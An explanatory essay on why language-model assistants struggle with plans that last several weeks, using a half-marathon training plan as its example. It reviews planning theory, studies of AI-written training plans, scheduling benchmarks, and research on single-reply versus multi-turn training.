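# Why language-model assistants struggle with plans that run for several weeks

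## What a plan of several weeks requires and what a chat session provides

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that produce text a small piece at a time. People ask them for recipes and code fixes, and also for help with projects that take weeks, such as training for a race, teaching a history unit or finishing a dissertation chapter. The first reply is often useful, but problems tend to appear later, when one week goes wrong and the plan for the following weeks no longer works.

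A multi-week plan is a set of steps towards a stated goal, spread over at least two weeks, with an end point. The end point is the date or condition at which the plan is over and someone can judge whether it succeeded. For example, "run the half marathon on 28 March" has an end point, but "get fitter" does not.

Suppose a runner starts training for that race on Monday 4 January 2027. The 21.1 km race falls on Sunday 28 March, the last day of week 12. The plan depends mainly on one long run each weekend, which has to grow from 8 km in week 1 to 18 km in week 10, in nine increases of about 1.1 km each. The runner trains more lightly in the last two weeks to be rested for the race.

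### The parts of a plan

AI researchers have worked on automated planning since around 1970, and their simplest version of the problem, classical planning, fits the runner fairly well. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, by Smith, Frank and Jónsson, explains it using a spacecraft. The planner begins with the facts that hold at the start and the goals, which are facts that must hold at the end. Each available action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The spacecraft can photograph an asteroid only if it has calibrated its camera and is pointing at the asteroid. Turning makes it point at a new target and stops it pointing at the old one. A plan is an ordering of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goals hold at the end.

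A planner can find such an ordering by working backwards. It picks an action that would achieve a goal, treats that action's preconditions as new goals, and repeats this until every remaining goal is already true at the start. To be ready for the race, the runner needs to run 18 km in week 10. That requires a run of about 17 km in week 9, and so on back to 8 km in week 1, which the runner can manage now.

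Goal-directed planning means choosing present steps by how they affect progress toward a goal, and revising them as the situation changes. Classical planning covers only the choosing. As Smith and his co-authors point out, its standard notation cannot express durations, resources, deadlines, or uncertainty about what an action will do. It also cannot represent events that the planner's own actions did not cause, such as an illness in February. Researchers have extended the notation to cover each of these, but the extended versions usually need much more computing time.

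A schedule, which is a plan whose steps have times, durations and resources, supplies some of what is missing. *Scheduling*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, distinguishes planning, or deciding what to do, from scheduling, or deciding how and when to do it. Resources can be reusable, like a tool or a machine, or consumable, like petrol. The runner's scarce resource is free time. The 18 km run takes about two hours at an easy pace, and the runner needs to have those two hours free on a particular weekend in March.

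The runner could fix all of this on 4 January and then carry it out. That approach assumes that the world will not change between the making of the plan and its execution, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) criticised early planning systems for making the same assumption. Later systems could monitor execution and plan again when something failed, but most assumed that the world would not change while they did so. A fixed plan suits a production line, where engineers have removed most of the surprises. In less orderly settings, the usual method is to plan some way ahead, carry out a step or two, check the current situation, and plan again from there. Replanning in this sense means changing the remaining steps after new information while keeping the goal and whatever still holds. Somebody has to check the situation and reopen the plan.

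### A document and a commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished two meanings of "plan" in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). A plan can be an abstract structure, roughly a rule that assigns actions to circumstances, or it can be the state of mind of a person who has that plan. The 1988 paper he co-wrote keeps the word for plans that an agent has adopted and calls the abstract structures "plans-as-recipes". A twelve-week table on a running website is a recipe, since people can read it without having a plan to run.

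Once the runner adopts the table, it affects other decisions. The runner has to work out how to fit in 12 km on the weekend of a wedding, and the table rules out a ski trip in the second week of March. The runner can also build on it, so it makes sense in January to book a hotel near the start line. Bratman and colleagues argued that plans serve this purpose for agents with limited time to think. An agent that has settled on what to do can stop weighing every alternative and spend its effort on working out how to do it.

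They also argued that adopted plans should be partial, because people cannot foresee much and detail about the distant future is often wasted. So an assistant's plan that sets out week 1 day by day but gives weeks 8 to 12 a line each is not necessarily bad, and may well be better than one that describes those later weeks with false precision. But someone has to fill in a partial plan as the time approaches, with enough detail to carry out the next stretch. Otherwise the runner reaches week 8 with only a line to follow.

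Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* suggests that how firmly the runner should hold to the plan depends on what the runner has newly learned. Someone who comes to believe that the intended act is impossible has to reconsider, while someone who finds another reason in its favour does not. Other cases are less clear, such as that of a theatre-goer who finds that tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Reconsidering might lead to a better evening, but it takes time, and other arrangements may already depend on the theatre. Bratman thought that people mostly settle such cases by habit, and that the habit is reasonable if it serves them well over the long run. The 1988 paper treated the same problem as one of design. An agent has to reconsider often enough to catch the surprises that matter, but it gets no benefit from having a plan if it reconsiders at every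 surprise.

Philosophers have disputed parts of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reviews the objections. The most awkward concerns a person whose good habit of sticking to plans leads, on one occasion, to a worse act. Bratman's early theory seems to imply that the habit is rational but the act is irrational. Some critics go further and deny that consistency among one's plans is a separate requirement, beyond the reasons for doing each thing. These disputes are about why a person ought to keep to a plan, and they don't affect the description of what an adopted plan does. That description raises a practical question about assistants: what does the filtering, the filling in and the reconsidering once the reply is on the screen? Bratman, Israel and Pollack were specifying an architecture for artificial agents, so software, and not only a person, could in principle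 do all three.

### What happens in a chat session

The simplest kind of chat session provides very little of what a plan of several weeks requires. The user types a request, the application passes it to the model, and the model produces one reply. Computation then stops until the user writes again.

Even within a conversation, continuity comes from resending the text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The guide adds that developers can write the assistant's earlier replies themselves. So when an assistant refers back to the training plan it produced an hour ago, it is reading that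 plan in the text it has just received. Each time, the plan reaches it as what Bratman calls a recipe, just as a plan the user copied from a magazine would.

A session is one continuous interaction between a user and an assistant. The twelve weeks of the half-marathon plan might contain one session or thirty, depending on how often the runner comes back. ChatGPT can also run reminders and repeated checks at set times, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Developers can also place a model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, stored notes, repeated turns and a way to recover from errors. Much of what AI systems now achieve on long tasks depends on harnesses, but a person who opens a chat window and asks for a training plan may be using hardly any of these features.

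### Steps, text, memory and calendar time

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found that the literature regularly fails to distinguish three properties: the number of steps in the task, the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), and the long-term memory of the system as a whole (information kept from one session to the next).

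Any of these can be large while the others are small. A harness can keep a model with a modest context window working for thousands of steps by summarising earlier steps, though a summary may omit an important detail. An assistant with a very large context window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. An assistant may remember for years that a user is vegetarian without ever having handled a task of more than three steps.

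The runner's plan requires little in two of these respects. It has ten long runs and a few dozen shorter ones. The plan and short weekly reports would come to perhaps two or three thousand words, far less than current models can take in. But the plan does require information to last from January to March.

A fourth quantity, the model's time horizon, is easy to confuse with the number of steps. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds at a set rate such as 50%. Chen and colleagues report that this length has grown roughly exponentially across recent models, a trend known mainly from measurements by the research organisation METR. Time horizon counts only working time. If a running coach gave our runner ten minutes a week, the whole job would be two hours of expert work, which is a short task by this measure. It still takes weeks because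 the facts that decide what to do in week 7 do not exist until week 6, however capable the planner is.

### Two weeks of illness

Suppose the runner is ill for all of weeks 5 and 6 and restarts in week 7 at the week 4 distance, about 11.3 km, which is a generous assumption after two weeks in bed. Three weekly increases remain to reach the 18 km peak in week 10, so the runner would have to add about 2.2 km a week, double the planned rate.

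| Week | Dates in 2027 | Original long run | Keeping the 18 km peak | Keeping the 1.1 km increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25–31 January | 11.3 km | 11.3 km | 11.3 km |
| 5 | 1–7 February | 12.4 km | ill | ill |
| 6 | 8–14 February | 13.6 km | ill | ill |
| 7 | 15–21 February | 14.7 km | 11.3 km | 11.3 km |
| 8 | 22–28 February | 15.8 km | 13.6 km | 12.4 km |
| 9 | 1–7 March | 16.9 km | 15.8 km | 13.6 km |
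| 10 | 8–14 March | 18.0 km | 18.0 km | 14.7 km |

At the old rate, the runner would reach 18 km in week 13, after the race, so either the peak distance or the goal must change. The runner can accept a longest run of about 14.7 km, or keep building through week 11 to about 15.8 km and give up a week of rest. Both options are replanning because the race stays the same, while entering a later race would change the goal. The best choice depends on whether the runner wants a good time on 28 March or just wants to finish.

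In Bratman's scheme, the runner now has to reconsider part of the plan. The race is still possible, but because of the illness the runner can't both increase by 1.1 km a week and reach the 18 km peak in week 10. One missed run in week 2 would have been more like the expensive theatre tickets, and most coaches would probably have left the plan alone.

Somebody has to notice all this between 1 February, when the illness begins, and the weekend of 20 February, when the next long run is due. That person needs to know that the runner missed two long runs, what today's date is, what the plan set for the coming weeks, and the reasons for its distances. The runner certainly knows about the missed runs. The reasons for the distances, if the assistant ever wrote them down, are in a conversation from early January. A table of distances alone is worse than no help, because a runner who opens it on 20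 February finds 14.7 km listed for week 7, three weeks after a last long run of 11.3 km.

Waiting makes the peak of 18 km in week 10 harder to reach. A cautious runner might restart at 11.3 km, go up to 12.4 km in week 8, and think about the peak only in week 9. Reaching it would then require increases of about 2.8 km a week.

A coach who met the runner every Tuesday would notice on 2 February that the runner was absent. In the simplest kind of chat, the assistant gets no signal of the absence. The runner has to come back, mention the illness, and supply the old plan if the session is a new one. Someone who has never trained for a race may leave out the plan and ask, on 15 February, only what to run today after being ill. "An easy 4 km" might be a good answer to that question, but it would not fix the problem with week 10.

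### Five explanations

Researchers and critics have offered several explanations for why assistants do badly with plans like this one. One is that if developers reward a model for single replies that people like, it may learn to favour what looks good at once and ignore later consequences. Another is that a model that produces text by choosing a likely next piece can imitate the look of a training plan without working back from the race to what week 7 requires. A third is that small errors add up, so even a reliable model will probably go wrong somewhere in a long enough chain of steps. A fourth is that the product around the model, in its plain form, has no clock to show that week 7 has arrived and no way to start a session. The last is that too little of January's plan, and of the reasons for it, carries over into the February session where the runner needs it.

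## What assistants write when asked for a plan of several weeks

Researchers have studied assistants' longer plans mostly in sport, where people routinely ask for 12 or 16 weeks of training and a coach can judge the answer. In *Artificial intelligence in sport*, Washif, Pagaduan and colleagues (2023) asked the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a 12-week strength programme for a 20-year-old with some lifting experience. Both models wrote three phases of four weeks with rising loads. GPT-4 began at 60–70% of the heaviest weight the trainee could lift once, moved to 70–80% and finished at 80–90%. For an advanced lifter, it began at 70–80%, finished at 90–95% and cut the sessions from five a week to four.

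The researchers, who had 10 to 20 years' experience designing such programmes, compared these with a standard textbook and found faults in the details. For example, GPT-3.5 gave rests of 90–120 seconds in every phase, although heavy lifting needs two to five minutes. They also noted that ChatGPT didn't offer to adjust the plan in response to feedback or progress. They hadn't tried reporting a bad week to it, so this finding covers only what the first reply left out.

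### What coaches thought of the plans

In *Reproducibility and quality of hypertrophy-related training plans*, Havers, Masur and colleagues (2024) had twelve outside coaches rate plans written by GPT-4, accessed through Microsoft Copilot, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. On 15 February 2024, two of the researchers each gave both models the same two requests. One was a single sentence asking for a plan to build muscle. The other asked for a 16-week plan and gave the trainee's age, lifting records, equipment and previous programme. The coaches rated the eight replies on 28 criteria, each from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), or marked a criterion as not applicable, which the researchers recorded as 0.

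In a second study, *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength* (Havers, Jelonnek and colleagues, 2025), ten coaches rated six plans that GPT-3.5 (through ChatGPT and Copilot) and Gemini wrote on 30 April 2024. Every request was detailed and specified a 16-week plan. The table gives the lowest and highest median score among the plans in each group.

| Point rated | 2024 study, one-sentence request | 2024 study, 16 weeks, muscle | 2025 study, 16 weeks, muscle | 2025 study, 16 weeks, strength |
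|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan overall | 0–3 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Defined goal | 0.5–3.5 | 3–4 | 3–3.5 | 3–4 |
| Test of starting level | 0 | 0 | 2.5–3 | 2.5–4 |
| Tests of training effects | 0 | 0–0.5 | 2.5–3.5 | 2–3 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0–0.5 | 2.5–3 | 3–3.5 |

A 0 here means that more than half of the coaches chose "not applicable", presumably because they found no test or monitoring in the plan to rate. The detailed request in the 2024 study had even mentioned a body composition scale "for monitoring purposes". These rows matter because replanning depends on testing and monitoring.

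The 2025 scores are higher in those rows, probably because the two panels used the form differently. GPT-3.5 was older and weaker than GPT-4, so it is unlikely to have written better tests. Agreement within each panel was also very low. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It ranged from 0.046 to 0.216 across the plans in the first study and from −0.051 to 0.001 in the second. Kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, which somewhat exaggerates how much the raters differed, but a half-point gap between two assistants is still very weak evidence that one is better.

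The researchers' notes on the plans are more informative. One GPT-4 reply recommended training each muscle group at least twice a week but set out a week that trained each group only once. ChatGPT's muscle-building plan told the trainee to add weight, repetitions or sets every one to two weeks but didn't say how hard any lift should be. Both papers call the replies "weekly training plans", which suggests that some of them consisted of one typical week plus general advice on how to progress. If so, the trainee had to work out the full 16 weeks from it. At least one plan, however, varied the number of sets from week to week.

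In *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training*, Puce, Żmijewski and colleagues (2025) asked swimmers as well as coaches to rate training plans that ChatGPT-4 had written for elite swimmers. The plans covered only one week. The 23 coaches gave average scores of 3.6 for the distance swimmers' plan and 3.7 for the sprinters', while the 36 swimmers gave 2.8 and 3.1. About 65% of the coaches found the plans usable with minor changes, compared with 28% of the swimmers.

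All these ratings are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini, which newer models have long since replaced. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the quality of what an assistant writes in late 2026. The plans were also rated before anyone had followed them.

### Requests that name no duration

GPT-3.5 wrote a 12-week plan when asked for one in 2023, and newer models should be able to do the same. So the complaint that assistants give advice for today and no schedule must be about requests that name no duration, or about the quality of the plan and its upkeep after the first day.

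The one-sentence request in the 2024 study is the closest evidence on the first possibility. GPT-4 wrote a training plan both times. Gemini wrote one once, and the other time gave only general principles of resistance training. The coaches' median scores for a defined goal were also mostly lower for these answers than for answers to the detailed request. But the detailed request added the trainee's history, equipment and preferences as well as the 16-week duration, so the comparison can't show the effect of naming a duration alone. The rating form also had no item for whether a plan had a final date. Its "set endpoint" item refers to how close to exhaustion the lifter should stop a set of repetitions.

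According to Havers and colleagues, an evaluation by Zaleski and colleagues found ChatGPT's exercise advice 90.7% accurate but only 41.2% comprehensive when measured against standard guidelines. Puce and colleagues add that the gaps included frequency, intensity, duration and type of activity. Correct advice with parts missing is roughly what the complaint describes. However, "duration" in exercise advice usually means the length of a session, so these results don't show how many plans lacked an end point.

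None of these studies counted how often an assistant sets a date, a number of weeks or a finishing condition when the user gives no duration. The complaint is common, but the studies don't show how often the problem occurs. A fair count would use requests for which a human coach would have set an end point, since someone who asks how to get fitter may not want one. It would also score clarifying questions separately, since an assistant that asks "by when?" has arguably done better than one that makes up a 12-week deadline.

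### Schedules that a program can check

A program can check whether a schedule breaks a stated rule, whereas coaches can disagree about what makes a good plan. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) uses such checks to test nine models on project scheduling. The simplest problems contain only precedence rules, which require one task to finish before another starts, and the number of rules rises from 1 to 200. A harder set adds resource downtime, earliest start times, deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. A third set uses the same kinds of rules in a scenario about moving servers between two data centres.

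A solver, a conventional program that searches for schedules satisfying a set of rules, first confirms that each problem has a valid answer. The model then reads the problem in English and has to schedule every task in a single reply, without tools. A checking program fails the schedule if it breaks any rule.

A sample problem in the paper shows how the rules interact. Task 2 takes 8 units of time, can't start before time 14, and needs a resource that is out of service from 18 to 20. It would run into the outage if it started at 14, so it has to wait until 20. Task 6 takes 7 units and can't start until task 2 is finished. Task 1 takes 5 units, has to follow task 6, and must finish by time 47. The three tasks need 20 of the 33 units between time 14 and task 1's deadline, so the delay to task 2 uses up 6 of the 13 spare units. The full problem has 12 tasks and dozens of such rules.

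Jain and Wetter scored each model by its share of valid schedules, weighting each level in proportion to its number of precedence rules. A perfect score is 1. The first column below gives results on problems with the same five-layer structure as the harder set.

| Model | Precedence rules only | All kinds of rule | Data-centre story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
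| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that the interaction of rules is the main bottleneck. The results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but GPT-5's performance fell very little when the extra rules were added, and o3's didn't fall at all. Both did much worse on the data-centre story, which uses the same kinds of rule, so how a problem combines and describes its rules seems to matter too. Somewhat surprisingly, precedence violations made up 94% of o3's errors, while missed start times and deadlines accounted for only 3% to 12% of each model's errors.

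*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems from established research collections, covering factory jobs, projects, nurses' shifts and university timetables. The researchers used templates to put each problem into English, varying the wording, the names and the order of the rules. A program again checked every compulsory rule. The best model, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, produced valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, and the average across all 13 was 15.2%.

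Success rates varied widely by kind of problem. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the factory problems but only 22% of the project problems in which each activity has one fixed duration. On those project problems, its success rate fell from 57% with about 30 activities to 23% with about 60, and to 4% with 90 or more. On a subset of 470 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 84.0% when the wording was plain and 61.5% when all three kinds of variation in presentation were present. For five of the weaker models, changing only the order of the rules altered the number of violations by more than chance would explain.

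The test conditions probably lowered the scores. The instructions barred tools and code and required the reply to begin with the first line of the schedule, so the models could not write out their reasoning before answering. Sharma and Sharma left longer reasoning for later research.

These results have limited relevance to the half-marathon plan, which has a single sequence of long runs to fit around a few busy weekends before one race date. The best models of 2025 could already handle much longer sets of precedence rules, so difficulty with formal scheduling is a weak explanation for a thin running plan. That difficulty would matter more in a house renovation where an electrician, a plasterer and a plumber each need the same room and are away in different weeks.

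### Giving the search to a solver

An assistant with the right tools can write the scheduling problem as code and let a solver search for a valid schedule. Sharma and Sharma tried this with nine of their models on the 470 problems in varied wording. GPT-5.4 rose from 8.5% valid schedules to 39.6%, and went from solving none of the factory problems to solving all of them. Two other models improved, but six did worse, including Llama 3.3, which fell from 10.2% to 0.6%. The average across the nine rose only slightly, from about 16.5% to 17.4%. They did not try it with GPT-5.5.

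The solver is rarely the problem. It works only with the rules it receives, so if the model leaves one out, the solver can return a schedule that is excellent under the remaining rules but breaks the missing one. A follow-up paper, *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), describes a language designed to make the translation easier for smaller models. It has only seven kinds of statement. One declares a task, a second sets the order of two tasks, and a third forbids a task at certain times. A separate program converts these statements into the solver's format.

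The two best smaller models produced valid schedules for 55.3% and 28.3% of 300 problems this way, compared with 21.7% and 7.0% when they wrote solver code themselves. At least half of the valid schedules matched the best known result. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from putting the problem into code, though the better model still failed on nearly half of the problems.

Stronger models with more time can do far better when they start from an exact statement of the problem. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models a coding environment and open-source tools. One model wrote a program that found a shorter schedule for a factory problem with 100,000 operations than any published result from the leading commercial solvers. Without changes, the program improved the best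 known schedules for all ten problems in that family. With equal computing time on these ten, its schedules were within 1.8% of the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.6–5.8% for CP Optimizer, a commercial solver from IBM. CP Optimizer was still better on one group of problems that included transport between machines.

Finding a schedule for problems like these is no longer much of an obstacle. But the models were given a data file listing every operation and its duration, along with the rules, the output format and a target to beat. A person who types "help me train for a half marathon" supplies almost none of this. Before a solver could help, the assistant would need to ask for the race date, the free weekends and the longest recent run, and decide how fast the distance can safely grow.

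## The view that training rewards the single reply

Assistants often guess which weekends a runner has free instead of asking. One explanation is that developers trained them on judgements of single replies, and a question rarely looks like the best reply.

### How preference training works

Language models first learn to continue text from a huge collection of documents. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two replies to a user's message, and a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better reply. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any reply a score that predicts what people would pick. The developers then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from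 the choices.

Each choice a rater makes covers very little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the training data as preferences between two pieces of text in an individual instance. Someone who compares two half-marathon training plans in January doesn't find out which one got a runner to the start line in March.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual methods for training on multi-turn conversations treat everything up to the user's latest message as fixed background and adjust only the last reply. This makes training a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a situation, makes one choice and collects a reward, after which the situation is over. If a question in turn 1 leads to a better plan in turn 3, these methods give the question no credit.

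The fixed background is also a problem because another model, or an earlier version of the same one, usually wrote the assistant's side of those earlier turns. The assistant therefore learns to finish conversations it did not conduct, but when people use it, it has to continue its own conversations, which include its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues think this mismatch helps explain why models struggle to ask for missing information and to correct themselves.

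In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) call such training objectives myopic, meaning they reward an action only for its immediate result. An assistant trained this way tries to settle the whole request at once by putting as much information as possible into one reply. In their view, it cannot learn strategies such as asking about a traveller's preferences before planning a trip.

### The sum of the replies and the value of the conversation

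*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) states the objection formally. Suppose the user has a goal g and the conversation has K turns. Single-turn training rewards each reply separately, for a total of R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K. The user cares instead about R*, the value of the whole conversation for reaching g. A higher total does not guarantee a higher R*.

Invented scores for the runner show how the two can differ. Raters might give a complete 12-week plan 8 out of 10 and a question about free weekends only 4. If the assistant starts with the plan, the runner replies that two March weekends are impossible, and the patched plan earns 6. If it starts with the question, it then writes a plan around the runner's answer and earns 9. The conversation that began with the plan scores 14 in total, against 13 for the other, even though the other gives the runner a better plan. Training on the first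 reply's score alone favours the plan by even more, 8 to 4.

Wu and colleagues replaced the single-turn score with a "multiturn-aware reward". For each candidate reply, a second model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The system scores the finished conversation on how well the result matches a reference solution, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging another model judges the exchange to be. The reward for the original reply is the average score over several simulated continuations, so the assistant can now be rewarded for asking a question when the user's answer improves the rest of the conversation.

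The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to edit documents, write code and solve competition mathematics problems. In each task, a simulated user revealed its needs over several turns. They compared the trained model with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Instructed to ask | Trained on simulated futures |
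|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to target text (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement over the best comparison, is the average of three relative gains, which amount to between 1.8 and 4 points on the original scales. On documents, the plain instruction produced more than half of the improvement. The interactivity score rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but this is less surprising because the training directly rewarded engaging conversation.

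The study also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. About 57% of the trained model's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of the original model's users. Some complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

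These conversations lasted 28 minutes on average, and the most cost-effective simulations extended only two turns ahead. The study therefore supports the claim that training on later turns changes how an assistant behaves within a session. It didn't test whether the change would help an assistant follow a plan over several weeks.

### Why a complete answer beats a question

One example from the coding task shows the preference for complete answers. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how. The original model wrote a complete function that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asked which method the user wanted and how to handle errors. Wu and colleagues scored both replies in several ways. A model used to judge helpfulness gave the complete function a higher score. Both replies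 scored zero on correctness, because the function was wrong and the other reply had not yet given an answer. Only the rewards that included simulated future turns scored the clarifying questions much higher.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on the immediate scores. On the document task, the versions trained on simulated futures did better than these on quality, length and interactivity. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of the single-reply explanation, because the starting model and the task stayed the same while the reward changed.

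Raters have similar reasons to prefer a complete half-marathon plan. Twelve filled-in weeks look like work done, and the rater, who won't be following the plan, won't discover that it overlooks, for example, the runner's wedding plans in February. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists related errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. A reply that asks how many hours the runner can train is short and gives them nothing to use yet.

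Asking questions has drawbacks too. On a set of questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous, GPT-4o asked for clarification in only 15% of the ambiguous cases, while Wu and colleagues' trained model did so in 53%. But the trained model answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90% before training. If an assistant asks the runner eight questions before writing anything, the runner may well stop using it.

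*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) handles this trade-off in the labelling. Annotators see the answer that a question leads to before they compare the question with a direct answer, and ties go to the direct answer. The labels therefore reward asking about the race date, which changes the whole plan, but not about the colour of the runner's shoes.

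### Answering before the facts arrive

The single-reply explanation predicts that assistants will commit to an answer too early when people supply the facts bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They took 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

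In one of the arithmetic tasks, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that knows only the first two facts can confidently answer three hours. When it learns about the melting, it has to drop that answer. Eight snowballs melt each hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so the correct answer is five hours.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when a task was split across several messages than when it was given in one. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so splitting the task had lost little information. The models' best results on each task fell by only 16%. Most of the decline came from inconsistency, as the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason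 at length before answering, did no better than the others.

Laban and colleagues also sorted the coding and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Waiting may not have caused the whole difference, since models may wait more often on particular kinds of problem. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, which left too little variation to study.

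Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the facts one at a time, 76.6 when the user also restated them all at the end, and 90.9 when it received them as a list with no earlier conversation. Its own wrong attempts, still in the conversation, probably account for much of the remaining gap. Warning the models that the request might be incomplete raised scores by about one point.

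Newer models have the same weakness, but to a somewhat lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests and found a drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. *ToolTurns* (2026) used a different kind of test, giving models a request and then follow-ups that depended on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of that decline may come from the grading, because the judge could not see evidence from earlier requests.

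None of these tests varied how the models had been trained, so they can't show where the habit came from. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but fail because of a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives some support to the claim about ability. It trained five models to hold back in early turns and then answer as they would if all the facts had come in one message, which largely closed the gap. This result makes a lack of ability an unlikely cause, but it does not prove that earlier training created the habit.

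### Training on long runs

The view that training rewards single replies is out of date for much of what developers now do. They also train models as agents, which take many actions in a row, see the results and receive a reward for the finished task. If single-reply training were the only reason assistants struggle with long plans, agent training should have greatly reduced the difficulty.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared small Qwen3 models before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning on four kinds of task. They could score individual actions in two of them. In FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the value of every move. In coding, they could run tests on the program after each step. They put the old and new versions of the model in identical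 situations and sampled 16 actions from each.

The trained model chose the better action in 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those on the grid, so its single steps were no better than the untrained model's and perhaps slightly worse. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From the same faulty positions, the trained model completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

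The improvement also depended on having enough turns. With all 70 turns available on the grid, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of puzzles in at least one of eight tries, up from 61.6% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7%, down slightly from 30.3%. Varying the turn limit during training raised the score with a quarter of the turns to 37.6% without harming performance at the full limit.

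These results partly weaken and partly support the single-reply explanation. Training on whole runs improves recovery from errors, which is close to what the runner needs in February. But a chat user may exchange three messages and leave, which resembles the short limit under which the improvement disappeared. A model could therefore be good at recovering from errors in a long coding job and still write the same hasty first plan for a runner. This comparison is only suggestive, because the study used small models and its tasks gave feedback within seconds.

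### Rewards that arrive after weeks

In principle, developers could extend the same method to the runner and reward the assistant on 28 March. The simplest obstacle is time, because each runner supplies one result after 12 weeks and training needs thousands. By the time those results arrive, the developer has probably replaced the model that wrote the January advice. Zhou and colleagues point out that learning from live interaction with people is slow and expensive even in ordinary conversations, and that some common methods cannot reuse old conversations.

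It is also hard to decide what deserves the reward. A good finishing time could be due to sound advice in week 3, cool weather, or the runner ignoring the assistant. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as more steps separate an action from its reward. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a method that passed the reward back through every small piece of text took more than 10 days to learn a single task, while a simpler method that copied successful attempts took less than a day.

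Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, add that people with the same goal write very different messages, so the outcome of any one conversation is a poor measure of how well the assistant did. They train a second model to predict the final outcome from the text, and use its estimates to divide the final reward among the turns. In one mathematics tutoring conversation, the largest share soon went to the first reply, which had cleared up an ambiguity. The method outperformed several alternatives in tutoring, document writing and medical consultations.

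All of those conversations used a simulated user and ended within a session. A developer could simulate 12 weeks of running in minutes, including an illness in week 5, and this seems the most practical way to avoid the wait. The assistant would then learn how illness, motivation and tired legs work in the simulation, including any errors.

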